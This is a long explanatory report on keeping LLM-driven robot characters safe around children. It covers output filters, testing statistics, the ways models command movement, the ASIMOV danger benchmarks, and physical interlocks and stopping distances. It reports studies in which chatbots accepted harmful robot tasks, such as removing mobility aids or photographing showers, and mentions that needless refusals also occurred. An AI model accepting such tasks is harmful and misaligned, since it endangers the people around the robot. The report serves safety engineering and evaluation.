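A filter with high published accuracy can still make many mistakes in a busy venue. Suppose a robot has 1,500 exchanges a day, and its model gives one bad reply in every 1,000. That is 1.5 bad replies a day, or about 548 a year. A filter that catches 99% of them still lets through about 5.5 a year. If it also wrongly blocks 2% of good replies, it blocks about 30 good replies a day.

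Of the roughly 31 replies the filter blocks in a day, only one or two are bad. A developer can make the filter less strict so that it blocks fewer good replies, but it will then let more bad ones through.

These sums assume that the filter is equally good at catching every kind of bad reply, which is unlikely. The model and the filter usually receive only the same transcript, so a mishearing affects both, and neither can detect a hazard such as a step between the child and the robot. They may also have been trained on similar text, which would make them weak on the same slang or languages.

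The 99% score comes from a set of test replies. If the people who chose those replies did not consider "Come here!" dangerous, the score does not measure that risk.

The table shows how much this matters. The third row covers a hypothetical case in which a fifth of bad replies are of a kind the filter catches only half the time.

| Arrangement | Bad replies spoken in a year | Good replies blocked in a day |
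|---|---|---|
| No filter | 548 | 0 |
| One filter that catches 99% of every kind | 5.5 | 30 |
| One filter that catches 99% of most kinds, but half of the difficult fifth | 59 | 30 |
| Two 99% filters with unrelated errors | 0.05, or one in 18 years | 59 |
| Two 99% filters that miss the same bad replies but block different good ones | 5.5 | 59 |

A second filter could almost eliminate bad replies, but only if it misses different ones from the first. A single blind spot shared by both filters makes the result more than ten times worse. A text filter from a different supplier may still miss the same replies. A check that uses other information, such as a sensor that shows where the child is standing, is more likely to catch them.

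The system also needs something to say when the filter blocks a reply. *ELLA* asks for another reply, which keeps the conversation going, but the new one comes from the same model and has to pass the same filter. A line written in advance is safer if it suits even the most serious situation in which the character might say it. For example, "Let's ask one of the people who work here" is a slightly odd response to a question about dinosaurs, but a useful one for a child who can't find her mother.

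### Review by a person, and the time each check takes

A human reviewer can catch things that a text filter misses, especially if they can see the visitor. But at 1,500 exchanges in a ten-hour day, a new reply arrives every 24 seconds on average, and much more often at busy times. On the assumed figures, the reviewer would review about 999 harmless replies for every bad one. People find it hard to stay alert when doing this kind of work.

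Sending the reviewer only the replies the filter blocks would be less tiring. The reviewer could release the good ones but would never see the bad replies the filter missed. Reviewing content before opening, as with *ELLA*'s stories, avoids both the fatigue and the waiting.

Response time is the other constraint. If visitors expect an answer within about a second, a person who takes three seconds to read and approve a reply makes the conversation awkward. In early workshops for *ELLA*, the robot took about ten seconds to reply, and children talked over it or lost interest. The researchers shortened the wait partly by playing the start of the speech while the software produced the rest.

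A filter delays the robot's reply because it takes a moment to run and may have to wait for the model to finish writing. Developers can compromise by filtering one sentence at a time, so that the filter checks the second sentence while the robot speaks the first.

Checking a reply one sentence at a time fails when the sentences are dangerous only in combination. For example, the filter may pass "I know a great hiding place" and then block "It's behind the stage." By then the child has heard half the suggestion and may start looking. Checking the whole reply before the character speaks is safer, and a short prewritten phrase or a turn of the head can fill the pause.

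A character with prewritten lines needs only enough time to choose one. A fixed procedure with buttons requires even less processing, and Pepper could respond to a button press as soon as the child lifted their finger.

### How many clean tests are enough

Developers can train a model to avoid bad replies before they add any filter. Disney received a second patent on 10 November 2026 for a way of doing this with digital characters. Nebula's *Disney patents method for training AI characters to speak in character* reproduces the main claim, which has these steps:

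1. Train a model on material about the character's world.
2. Have it produce conversation, and use that to train it against invented facts or undesirable expressions.
3. Have it produce more conversation, and use that to train it in the character's manner.
4. Ask it a scripted question and score the answer.
5. Approve the model for use with people if the score is high enough, and otherwise train it further.

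The order matters because training a model in one thing can weaken what it learned earlier. A cheeky character could lose some of its caution in step 3, and the score in step 4 is the only check that would reveal this. The claim sets out what Disney wants to protect legally, so it doesn't show how many questions the company would ask in practice.

Statisticians have a simple way to work out what a run of successful tests proves. Suppose each test has the same chance, p, of a bad reply, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no bad replies in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

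(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At 1,500 exchanges a day, that would be 1.5 failures a day, the same as the unfiltered robot in the example above. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show it. To show that the robot will average less than one failure a year, a developer would need about 1.6 million tests without a failure.

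The same rule shows the limits of the research trials. *ELLA* reports 682 uses of four follow-up strategies across the ten homes. Even if a reviewer had found all of those replies suitable, the failure rate could still have been 0.44%, which would mean between six and seven bad replies a day at the busy venue.

One bad reply in 3,000 tests raises the upper limit from 1.5 to about 2.4 failures a day. The developer can fix the fault, but can't then drop that test and count the other 2,999 as free of failures, because the changed system is a new one and needs new tests.

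The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. Asking 300 questions ten times each gives less evidence than asking 3,000 different questions, because a model that answers a question well once will probably do so again. A supplier may also update a cloud model without changing its name, after which the old results no longer apply. The rule counts all failures equally, so the developer has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and should count dull answers separately from invitations to climb a barrier.

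### Simulated children and staged trials

No team of human testers can hold 1.6 million conversations, so developers use simulated users. Arif and colleagues, for example, used a language model to simulate a curious child. A developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight and vary the child's age and mood. A speech program can also read the child's words aloud over recorded crowd noise to test the robot's speech recognition.

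Real children are harder to imitate. In one of *ELLA*'s recordings, a girl told the robot to wait and ran off to fetch her toy axolotl. The robot answered "What a bright pink idea!" and continued with its question while she called to it from another part of the house. In another, an older sibling whispered the answers to a younger one, and the robot praised the younger child for them. A boy retelling a story trailed off into "blah blah blah" while his father told him to focus.

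A simulator will seldom produce such scenes unless someone thinks to ask for them. The rule of three then bounds the failure rate only for simulated children. If similar models play the child, write the replies and grade them, they may also share another blind spot. Simulation is most useful for finding faults cheaply, and finding none is weak evidence that the character is safe.

Staged trials bring in real people gradually, with closer supervision at first. The *ELLA* researchers interviewed parents and educators, then took prototypes to families for twelve supervised workshops before leaving the robot in anyone's home. In the first three workshops, the ten-second delay became apparent and some children found the robot "scary". In the next three, the stories proved too complicated, and in the three after that, the questions came at the wrong points. The researchers added the filter only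 in the last three, while preparing for use without a researcher in the room.

Sundstedt and colleagues plan a similar progression for TalBot, from the laboratory to 15-minute sessions in preschools and then to a study of five to ten children with more serious language difficulties. A theme park could begin with its own staff, continue with invited families on a quiet morning, and then open for short periods with an employee beside the robot. The park should include young children well before the opening, because most of the problems found in *ELLA*'s workshops will not appear in a trial with adults.

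Even a one-week public trial is useful. At 1,500 exchanges a day, it would produce 10,500 exchanges, and if none were failures, the upper limit would fall to about 0.4 failures a day. But someone has to check every exchange to confirm that there were no failures.

### Keeping records

Those checks depend on logs. *ELLA* recorded sound and video and kept transcripts, so the researchers could tell that a recognition error had caused the missing story. From the robot's replies alone, they might have blamed the language model. A venue's log should therefore include the sound, the transcript, the reply or chosen line, the filter's decision and the version of each model. Logging adds almost no delay, because the software can do it after the robot has answered.

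Reading logs at random is a slow way to find rare faults. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, an employee who reads 100 exchanges a day will find one about every ten days. Reviewers can find faults faster by starting with replies that the filter blocked, conversations that ended abruptly and exchanges where staff stepped in, then adding a random sample to look for faults that none of these signs reveal.

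Good logs conflict with privacy because they contain children's voices and faces. TalBot's designers kept personal information out of the game and sent only the children's voice data to an outside company, for speech recognition. A venue could delete recordings after a few days unless staff had marked them for investigation, but it would then have no recording to check if a parent complained a month later about something nobody had marked.

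## How language models move a robot

A language model can influence a robot's movements as well as its speech, but it seldom drives the motors itself. It usually issues a short command, such as "wave" or "walk forwards", and other programs turn the command into movement. The harm a bad command can do depends largely on how much those programs leave for the model to decide.

### From a command to a moving leg

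Disney's engineers have published detailed accounts of two walking characters. Grandia, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character*, describe a two-legged droid that is 66 cm tall and weighs 15.4 kg. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, describe the walking snowman, which is 88.7 cm tall without its hair and weighs 14.9 kg. Like Olaf, the droid takes its commands from a human operator, not a language model. Each command passes through four layers:

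1. Operator interface. On the droid's handheld controller, one joystick moves the body and the other moves the gaze. Buttons start short animations such as a nod for "yes".
2. Animation engine. This program combines a background loop of small movements, the animations the operator triggers, and the joystick commands. It blends each animation in gradually, so that the robot doesn't jerk.
3. Motion policy. One trained controller handles standing and another handles walking. Fifty times a second, the active policy sets a target position for each joint in the legs and neck.
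4. Motors. Software fills in the gaps between those targets to give the motors 600 positions a second.

The operator steers the droid, but the policy determines where each foot lands. The droid can walk forwards at up to 0.35 metres a second, or up to 0.7 while the operator holds down a button. It also has separate policies for set pieces such as a jump and a tantrum, during which the operator can't steer it.

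### What the training rewards

The policies learn in simulation, where software runs 8,192 virtual robots at once for about two days and scores them at every step. A robot gains points for matching the animators' reference movements and staying upright, and loses points for faults such as jerky motion. The simulator also shoves the robots at random so that the policies learn to recover balance.

Müller and colleagues added a penalty for overheating, because small motors in Olaf's slim, costumed neck have to hold up a heavy head. Without the penalty, one neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds as Olaf looked up and turned its head, and the researchers stopped the test to save the motor. The penalty applies whenever a motor breaks this rule:

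dT/dt ≤ γ (80 − T)

Here T is the motor's temperature in degrees Celsius, dT/dt is how fast it is rising, and γ is a fixed positive number. A cool motor may warm up quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero at 80 °C, and above that the motor has to cool down. With the penalty, the policy used less force early and brought the head closer to level as the motor approached the limit. Olaf repeated the movement for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the final minute.

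A second new penalty discourages sudden changes in a foot's vertical speed, so that the feet land more softly. It cut the average sound level by 13.5 decibels over a five-minute run. The researchers wanted quieter steps because heavy footsteps make the snowman less believable. A softer landing might also hurt less if Olaf stepped on a child's foot, but the researchers did not test that.

Such penalties make a fault rarer but don't rule it out, because the policy learns to balance each penalty against the rest of the score. No part of the score concerns people. The policy's inputs describe the robot's own body and the operator's commands, and include no camera image or distance to the nearest person. Bystanders often assume otherwise, and Grandia and colleagues heard them ask, "can the robot really see me?"

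If a child hugs the robot's leg, the policy receives only the effects, such as a tilting torso or a joint that lags behind its target. It will probably respond as it would to any shove, by pushing back or taking a step that the operator didn't ask for, and the robot may step on the child.

The droid's balance seems good. Grandia and colleagues report about ten hours of running at public events without a fall. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one fall every 3.3 hours. The droid could also step on someone without falling.

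### Four degrees of control

A language model could take over some of the operator's work. Grandia and colleagues suggest adding autonomy to the animation engine, because one person can manage only a limited number of buttons. The lower layers would handle a "walk forwards" command the same way whether it came from a model or a joystick. But the operator is also the only one watching the audience for the robot, so a developer who removes the operator has to add sensors and software to do the watching.

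In the most restricted arrangement, the model only picks gestures to accompany speech, as in *ELLA*. It can make the robot nod, frown or spread its arms, but not walk or grip. Errors come from choosing the wrong gesture or making it at the wrong time. Arms flung wide for "hooray!" are harmless on an empty stage but could hit a nearby child in the face. If software generates the gesture from the sound of the voice, as on the modified Unitree G1, nobody has seen the arm's exact path before the robot moves.

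A model has more influence when it chooses from a list of tested movements that includes walking, turning or handing something over. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe a method called SayCan, which gives each movement on the list a score:

score = (probability that the movement suits the request) × (probability that the robot can complete it)

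The language model estimates how likely a movement is to fit the words, and a second probability estimates how likely the robot is to perform it successfully. The robot performs the movement with the highest combined score. Engineers can test every movement in advance, and the model can't add new ones, but it can still choose a tested movement at the wrong moment, such as a step forward when a toddler is in the way. Neither probability measures harm, so a dangerous movement can get the highest score.

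A model that writes plans or code can combine tested movements in new orders and fill in details such as a distance. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model from Google DeepMind that works this way. In one demonstration, it fetched a snack by calling the navigation and arm functions of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The model can call only the functions its developers supply, but testing each function separately isn't enough. Extending the arm and turning around may each be safe alone, but turning around with the arm extended sweeps it through a circle that could be at the height of a child's head.

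A plan can also go wrong if the model misjudges when to move on to the next step. In Hansen and Xu's video tests, Gemini Robotics ER 2 identified how far a task had progressed, in five bands from start to finish, with 57.4% accuracy. It was better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot walking at the droid's top speed would cover 67 cm in that time.

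The model has the most freedom when it produces the movement itself. A vision-language-action model takes in images and instructions and outputs robot movements directly, without choosing from a list. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one that controls an entire humanoid, Apollo 2. When told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps and put it in place, a sequence no animator had drawn.

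Such a model can move the robot in almost any way that its joints, motors and any separate safety system allow. An error can enter anywhere between the camera image and the joint, and it is hard to trace because one network handles most of the steps. Parada writes that a smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. So few examples are unlikely to cover many of the ways a child might stand, reach or run nearby. Google DeepMind has released these movement models only to early-access partners, and none of the robot characters described so far is known to use one.

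A developer can add a check between the generated movement and the motors. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a system that turns typed prompts into whole-body movement on a Unitree G1. When the researchers typed "double backflip", which was known to produce unstable movement, the check blocked it and the robot stood still until the next prompt. In the same demonstration, the robot carried out "punch". Because a punch keeps the robot on its feet, a check for unstable movement would not block it, even if the punch could hit someone.

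### "Pick me up"

Suppose a four-year-old walks up to a humanoid character, raises her arms and says "Pick me up!" Her request can lead to a dangerous movement under any of the four degrees of control, but the movement differs with each degree.

| Degree of control | What the model might put out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures with speech | "Open arms", with a friendly reply | The arms hit a child who is already close, or draw her in towards the joints |
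| List of tested movements | "Step forward", or "lift" if the list includes it | The robot knocks her over, or lifts her with a movement tested only on boxes |
| Plan or code | Walk 0.5 m, crouch, close arms, stand up | The robot squeezes or drops her, although no single function was meant for lifting people |
| Vision-language-action model | A stream of joint movements | The robot grips and lifts her in a way nobody has tested, and may fall with her |

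When a robot selects its actions from a list, its behavior depends on which actions the developers include. Suppose a character can lift boxes as part of its show. The model might give "lift" a 70% chance of suiting a child's request, and the robot might have an 80% chance of completing it. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.56. "Wave" might get 20% and 99%, for a score of about 0.20, so the robot would select "lift" and try to lift the child. If the developers remove "lift" from the list while visitors are near, the robot cannot select it, whatever the child requests.

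That remedy is weaker for a model that writes plans, because the model can combine other functions into a lift. The developers would also need a rule in ordinary software that stops the arms from closing whenever a person is within reach. A vision-language-action model has no list of functions, so developers can't remove the lift from it. They can instruct the model not to lift people but, like Andrea's model, it may not always comply.

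A robot's body can be a better safeguard than its language model. Magnets hold Olaf's arms on, and the arms break away in a fall or impact, so Olaf is poorly suited to lifting a child, whatever controls it. A humanoid built to carry loads lacks this protection, so unless something else stops it, the child's safety depends on whether the model recognises that a request to lift the child is dangerous.

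### Whether models refuse harmful tasks

Azeem and colleagues tested that kind of judgement in two ways, both using only text. First, they gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, unfinished sentences about a robot's choice and compared the probabilities of different endings, much as SayCan does. The sentences described people by characteristics such as nationality, religion, disability and age.

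In one prompt, a robot in a museum had to choose which of two visitors to approach first. GPT-3.5 favoured British, American and Australian visitors over those of other nationalities by 38 percentage points on average, and Mistral 7B by 3. When choosing the robot's facial expression, GPT-3.5 picked sadness for some people, including those who were blind or paralysed, and happiness or surprise for most others. A robot that looks sad whenever a blind child arrives can cause emotional harm.

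These results apply only if the model receives such descriptions. A developer can leave them out of the prompt, but a visitor may still mention them or a camera program may infer them.

In the second test, the researchers asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate tasks for a robot with arms, a camera and a voice. The 31 harmful tasks included theft, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids. Four of these, such as picking out criminals by their appearance, were also impossible to do properly. The chatbots rated only the difficulty of each task in one version of the test, and both its difficulty and acceptability in another.

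| Failures | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Copilot (GPT-4) | Gemini | HuggingChat (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks rated acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmful tasks rated feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Impossible tasks rated feasible, both versions together | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All four chatbots accepted taking away mobility aids without permission. Their other answers depended heavily on wording. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. People who misuse a robot are more likely to describe the steps than to name the crime, so a filter that looks for alarming words would miss many of these requests. Asking the chatbots whether a task was acceptable reduced wrong decisions of all kinds, including needless refusals, from about a fifth of tasks to about an eighth.

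Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails once, and all four did. They compare this to grounding an aircraft when a critical part fails in an early test. The standard makes sense for a general-purpose robot that accepts any request. It is less informative about a museum guide with ten permitted movements, none of which could carry out a theft. The researchers suggest that testing a robot for one particular setting may be more appropriate. The models are three years old, they answered each version only once, and no robot moved during the test. The test is now more useful as a set of questions for new systems than as evidence about current models.

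### Judging physical danger

Google DeepMind has built a series of larger tests named ASIMOV. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, made the first version partly from ordinary images of homes and offices. One model proposed a risky change to each scene, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator produced the altered scene. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for it. One instruction tells a recycling robot to ignore a curious child next to it and crush the rubbish with its gripper.

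The same process produced rules to prevent the bad instructions. The researchers assembled these rules into robot constitutions, which are written in plain language and placed at the start of a model's prompt. With the best constitution, the model agreed with human raters 84.3% of the time on whether an instruction was undesirable, a higher rate than with no constitution or with human-written rules. Automatically refining the wording of one constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

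The model agreed with people on 84.3% of instructions and disagreed on nearly one in six, though some of those disagreements may have been needless refusals. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because rules have to suit local laws and customs. A theme park, for example, could add the rule "never lift a visitor". People can easily read and change such a rule, but it doesn't physically prevent the robot from lifting someone.

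In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, based on hospital injury reports and robot safety standards. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, along with smaller models. In 319 written scenarios, the three large models picked the most likely injury from four choices 92.3% of the time on average. One scenario described a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth.

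They did worse at judging what effect an action would have, which is the most important of these skills for a robot. The top score was 74% for judging whether an action would remove, reduce, increase or not change the risk, and 66% for judging how severe the likely injury would be after the action. A model may therefore recognise that a child could fall and still misjudge whether picking her up makes a fall more likely.

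Across 287 short generated video clips, accuracy at recognising risks was 27 percentage points lower than in text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Jindal and colleagues also asked the models to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips. If a model's answer is too late, the robot acts when it can no longer help.

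The third part of ASIMOV-2.0 tests a skill a robot would need when a child says "pick me up". The researchers gave each model an image and a limit on what the robot could do, and asked it to point to objects the robot could handle. One limit was 10 kg for one arm and 20 kg for both. A robot with that limit could lift most four-year-olds but not a typical seven-year-old, who weighs about 23 kg, and the model would have to judge the difference by eye. Across 164 pairs of images and limits, models broke the limit 38.6% to 75% of the time.

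Training on only 200 more examples, in which the model listed every object and checked each one against the limit, considerably improved a Google DeepMind robotics model, which then broke the limits less often than any of the other major models. Smaller, faster models, which can run on the robot itself and respond without waiting for a distant computer, generally scored lower.

Google DeepMind released its newest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Parada, it measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe movement calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid when a person approached and resumed work once the area was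 clear.

That behaviour suits a workshop better than a theme park, where the area around a popular character may not be clear all day. It also depends on detecting the person, and Azeem and colleagues cite earlier audits in which person detectors were more likely to miss children. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) explains that the company's robots therefore have separate low-level systems for tasks such as collision avoidance.

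*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model's behaviour but doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site. A venue would still have to decide that, even if the model scored well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, tells users to exercise discretion before using it in public environments. It also forbids safety-critical uses, including any where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which plainly includes lifting a child.

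## Protective stops and other physical interlocks

Nobody can rely on a language model to block every dangerous movement, so a robot character needs a separate means of stopping. Engineers call this a safety function, which senses a particular danger and acts to prevent or reduce the harm. The most familiar example is a protective stop, in which the robot halts automatically when a sensor or limit shows that someone is at risk. An interlock is a device or circuit that prevents a dangerous movement regardless of what the main software commands. For example, a switch can keep a robot's arms still while a stage gate is open.

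### Separating the model from the safety system

In a sound design, the model proposes a movement, and a simpler, more reliable system permits or stops it. The safety system can signal the model when it intervenes, so that the character can comment on a sudden halt. But the model must be unable to switch off the safety system or loosen its limits.

A language model makes a poor safety device because its answers vary and are sometimes slow. A visitor might also persuade it to lift a child, whereas a physical switch doesn't respond to what people say.

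The most detailed public account of such a separation is Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, which describes the safety system of Digit, a humanoid that moves goods in factories and warehouses. Early versions had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall over if communication failed. Later versions carry the controller on board, as a dedicated industrial computer that intervenes if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

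Even with that controller, Agility kept every Digit at its customers' sites behind physical barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the new Digit 5 is the first version intended to work near people without barriers. Agility, which sells the robot, also writes that robots serving the public will need far more advanced technology, and more evidence of safety, than robots among trained workers.

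### Design first, warnings last

Safety engineers reduce risk in a set order. They first design out as much of the hazard as they can, then add protective devices for what remains, and use warnings only for the risk left after that. Warnings come last because they work only if people notice, understand and obey them, whereas a light, soft robot stays light and soft even when its software crashes.

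Most humanoids are built in ways that make a fall dangerous to people nearby. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, a panel of robotics specialists. The average humanoid in its survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and nearly all have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. A robot character doesn't have to carry boxes, so its designers have more freedom. Olaf weighs less than a quarter of the survey average, and its arms come off in a fall. Designers can also lower the centre of gravity, pad the places most likely to touch someone, or choose a wheeled base that stays upright without power.

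Protective devices include barriers, sensors that trigger a stop, airbags, and an overhead frame that catches the robot if it falls. A stage show could hide such a frame in the scenery, but a character that wanders among visitors can't take one along.

Digit 5 gives visual and sound signals when it is about to move. These signals are useful among trained staff, but a four-year-old may not know what a flashing light means, and an interesting noise may bring her closer. She may also fail to understand a character's "Here I come!" as a warning, or move toward the character when she hears it.

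### Performance levels

Protective devices can fail, so engineers grade how reliably a safety function works. The international standard ISO 13849 has five grades, called performance levels, from a (the least reliable) to e (the most reliable). Each level corresponds to an average probability of dangerous failure per hour, according to IDEC, a maker of safety switches. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that stops the safety function from working when needed, or makes it less likely to work.

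| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Worst case within the level | Worst case for one robot running ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | One in 10,000 hours | One in 2.7 years |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | One in 100,000 hours | One in 27 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | One in 333,000 hours | One in 91 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | One in 1 million hours | One in 274 years |
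| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | One in 10 million hours | One in 2,740 years |

A venue with 100 robots at the bottom of level d could expect one such failure every 2.7 years. It would hurt someone only if a danger arose before staff noticed the fault.

Engineers choose the level a function needs by estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be without it. Prather and Keller write that the highest-risk safety functions of industrial robots typically need level d. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's onboard safety controller meets that level.

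Establishing level d through operation alone is impractical because, by the rule of three, it would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Digit robots had logged just over 65,000 hours by September 2026, which would support only level a even if none of them had failed dangerously. Engineers instead calculate the dangerous failure rate from the known failure rates of the parts, the number of duplicate circuits, and how many of its own faults the system detects.

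That calculation suits a switch or a simple controller but not a language model, which can give a dangerous answer even when every part of the computer is working.

### Stops, limits and timers

Engineers recognise three categories of stop, which differ in when the motors lose power.

| Stop category | What happens | Effect on an arm bolted to the floor | Effect on a two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
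| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Brakes hold the arm still | The robot may collapse or topple |
| 1 | The robot stops under control, then the motors lose power | The arm slows down, then the brakes hold it | The robot can sit or kneel first, if its controller still works |
| 2 | The robot stops under control and keeps its power | The arm holds its position | The robot keeps standing, but its joints can still move |

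Agility added a category 1 stop to Digit so that the robot could come to a controlled halt before losing power, including when communication failed.

Limits act earlier than stops, by keeping each movement within safe bounds. They work best in the electronics next to the motors, where a bad command from a higher layer can't bypass them. A speed limit shortens the stopping distance and reduces the energy of a collision. Halving the speed cuts that energy to a quarter. A torque limit caps how hard a joint can twist. If the elbow can exert at most 10 newton-metres and the hand is 25 cm from it, the elbow can press the hand against someone with a steady force of at most 40 newtons, about the weight of 4 kg. A moving arm can still strike harder because of its momentum. A reach limit keeps the arms within a set space, for example close to the body whenever the robot turns.

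These limits can make it harder for a two-legged robot to keep its balance. A robot that stumbles may need to take a quick step or swing an arm to stay upright, and a strict speed limit could turn the stumble into a fall. Prather and Keller point out that recovery movements can also create hazards. For example, an arm that swings out for balance may hit a child standing beside the robot.

A watchdog timer can stop the robot when its controller or network fails. The controller sends a signal many times a second, and each signal restarts the timer. If no signal arrives for, say, a tenth of a second, the timer triggers a stop. The timer can't detect a faulty controller that keeps sending its signal on time, so the robot still needs the limits.

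A movement command from a remote language model should also expire quickly. The droid's normal top speed is 0.35 metres a second. At that speed, it would travel 70 cm if a "walk forwards" command stayed in force for two seconds after the connection dropped, but only about 18 cm if the command expired after half a second. The robot needn't stop moving if it loses the speech model, because the character can fall back on a line written in advance.

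### Keeping enough distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps far enough from people to stop before it touches anyone. *ISO/TS 15066*, a specification for industrial robots, contains a formula for the distance, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* reproduces:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sp is the protective separation distance. The robot has to begin stopping when a person comes this close.
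- Sh is how far the person moves towards the robot while it reacts and stops.
- Sr is how far the robot moves while it reacts.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while it brakes.
- C is the allowance for reach, since a hand may extend past the point where the sensor detects the person.
- Zd is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the possible error in the robot's own position.

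*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* rewrites the three movement terms using speeds and times. If the person moves at speed v and the robot at speed u, and the robot takes time r to react and time b to brake steadily, then:

Sh + Sr + Ss = v(r + b) + ur + ub/2

The last term is halved because a robot that brakes steadily averages half its original speed while stopping. Suppose a character walks at 0.5 metres a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs 0.3 seconds to stop.

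| Distance covered | Adult walking at 1.6 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person, while the robot reacts and stops (Sh) | 0.64 m | 1.20 m |
| Robot, while it reacts (Sr) | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot, while it brakes (Ss) | 0.075 m | 0.075 m |
| Total before allowances | 0.77 m | 1.33 m |

Nearly all of the distance comes from the person's movement. Adding 0.1 m for sensor error and 0.5 m for an outstretched arm would increase the distance for a child to about 1.9 m, so the character would need an empty circle almost four metres across.

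The assumed walking speed strongly affects whether a robot stops in time. DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, says the standard specifies 1.6 metres a second. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* sets out a newer formula for machinery in general, which also allows for an approach speed of 2 metres a second. Neither speed covers a running child. If the robot in the example begins to react when the child is only 0.77 m away, they collide about 0.22 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 0.3 metres a second.

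A child may still run into a robot that has stopped in time. The formula ensures only that the robot isn't moving towards her when they collide.

The calculation also shows why the robot can't wait for a language model's decision before stopping. If a model took one second to decide that the child was in danger, the distance needed would grow from 1.33 metres to almost 4.5 metres. Slowing down in advance reduces the distance. At 0.1 metres a second, with the same reaction time and braking, the robot needs only about half a metre.

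### Characters that people hug

A robot that always keeps the distance in the formula can't hug anyone, because a hug requires contact. It could stand still while a child hugged it, but it couldn't walk up to her or put its arms around her. Roboticist Melonie Wise, quoted in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, describes the same problem for working humanoids, which are meant to touch things: "If your safety principle is never touch anything, it makes it very hard".

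A character meant for hugging needs power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. The right limits for a child depend on her size and on which part of her body the robot touches. Prather and Keller caution that the existing method applies to single robot arms on stable bases and to workers who intend to share a task with the robot. It is unknown how the method would apply to a whole humanoid or to a bystander who bumps into one.

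A venue could combine the two methods. The robot would keep its distance while walking, then plant both feet and move its arms slowly and with little force once a visitor was close. Switching between the methods is difficult because a robot that turns off its distance monitoring to hug one child also stops reacting to another child running up behind it. The safety system should therefore relax the distance requirement only on the side where the first child is standing, and only after confirming that the robot has stopped walking. The language model should not be able to make this change, even when it has invited the child to come closer.

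### How stopping can cause a fall

Cutting the power makes most industrial robots safe, because brakes hold a fixed-base arm in place. But a dynamically stable robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so it may fall when its motors stop. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Synapticon's *POSITRON Whitepaper* makes the same argument about robots of 70 kg and more. Both sources come from companies that sell safety systems, but the physics supports their argument.

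Treating the robot as a stiff, uniform rod gives a rough idea of the danger. If a rod as tall as the average humanoid is leaning by 5 degrees when the power fails, it hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later, with its top end moving at almost 7 metres a second. If the rod weighs 66 kg, the fall releases about 530 joules, roughly eight times as much as the fall of a rod with Olaf's height and weight. A real robot may crumple, which slows the fall but makes its direction harder to predict. Prather and Keller warn that the robot could trap a toddler underneath.

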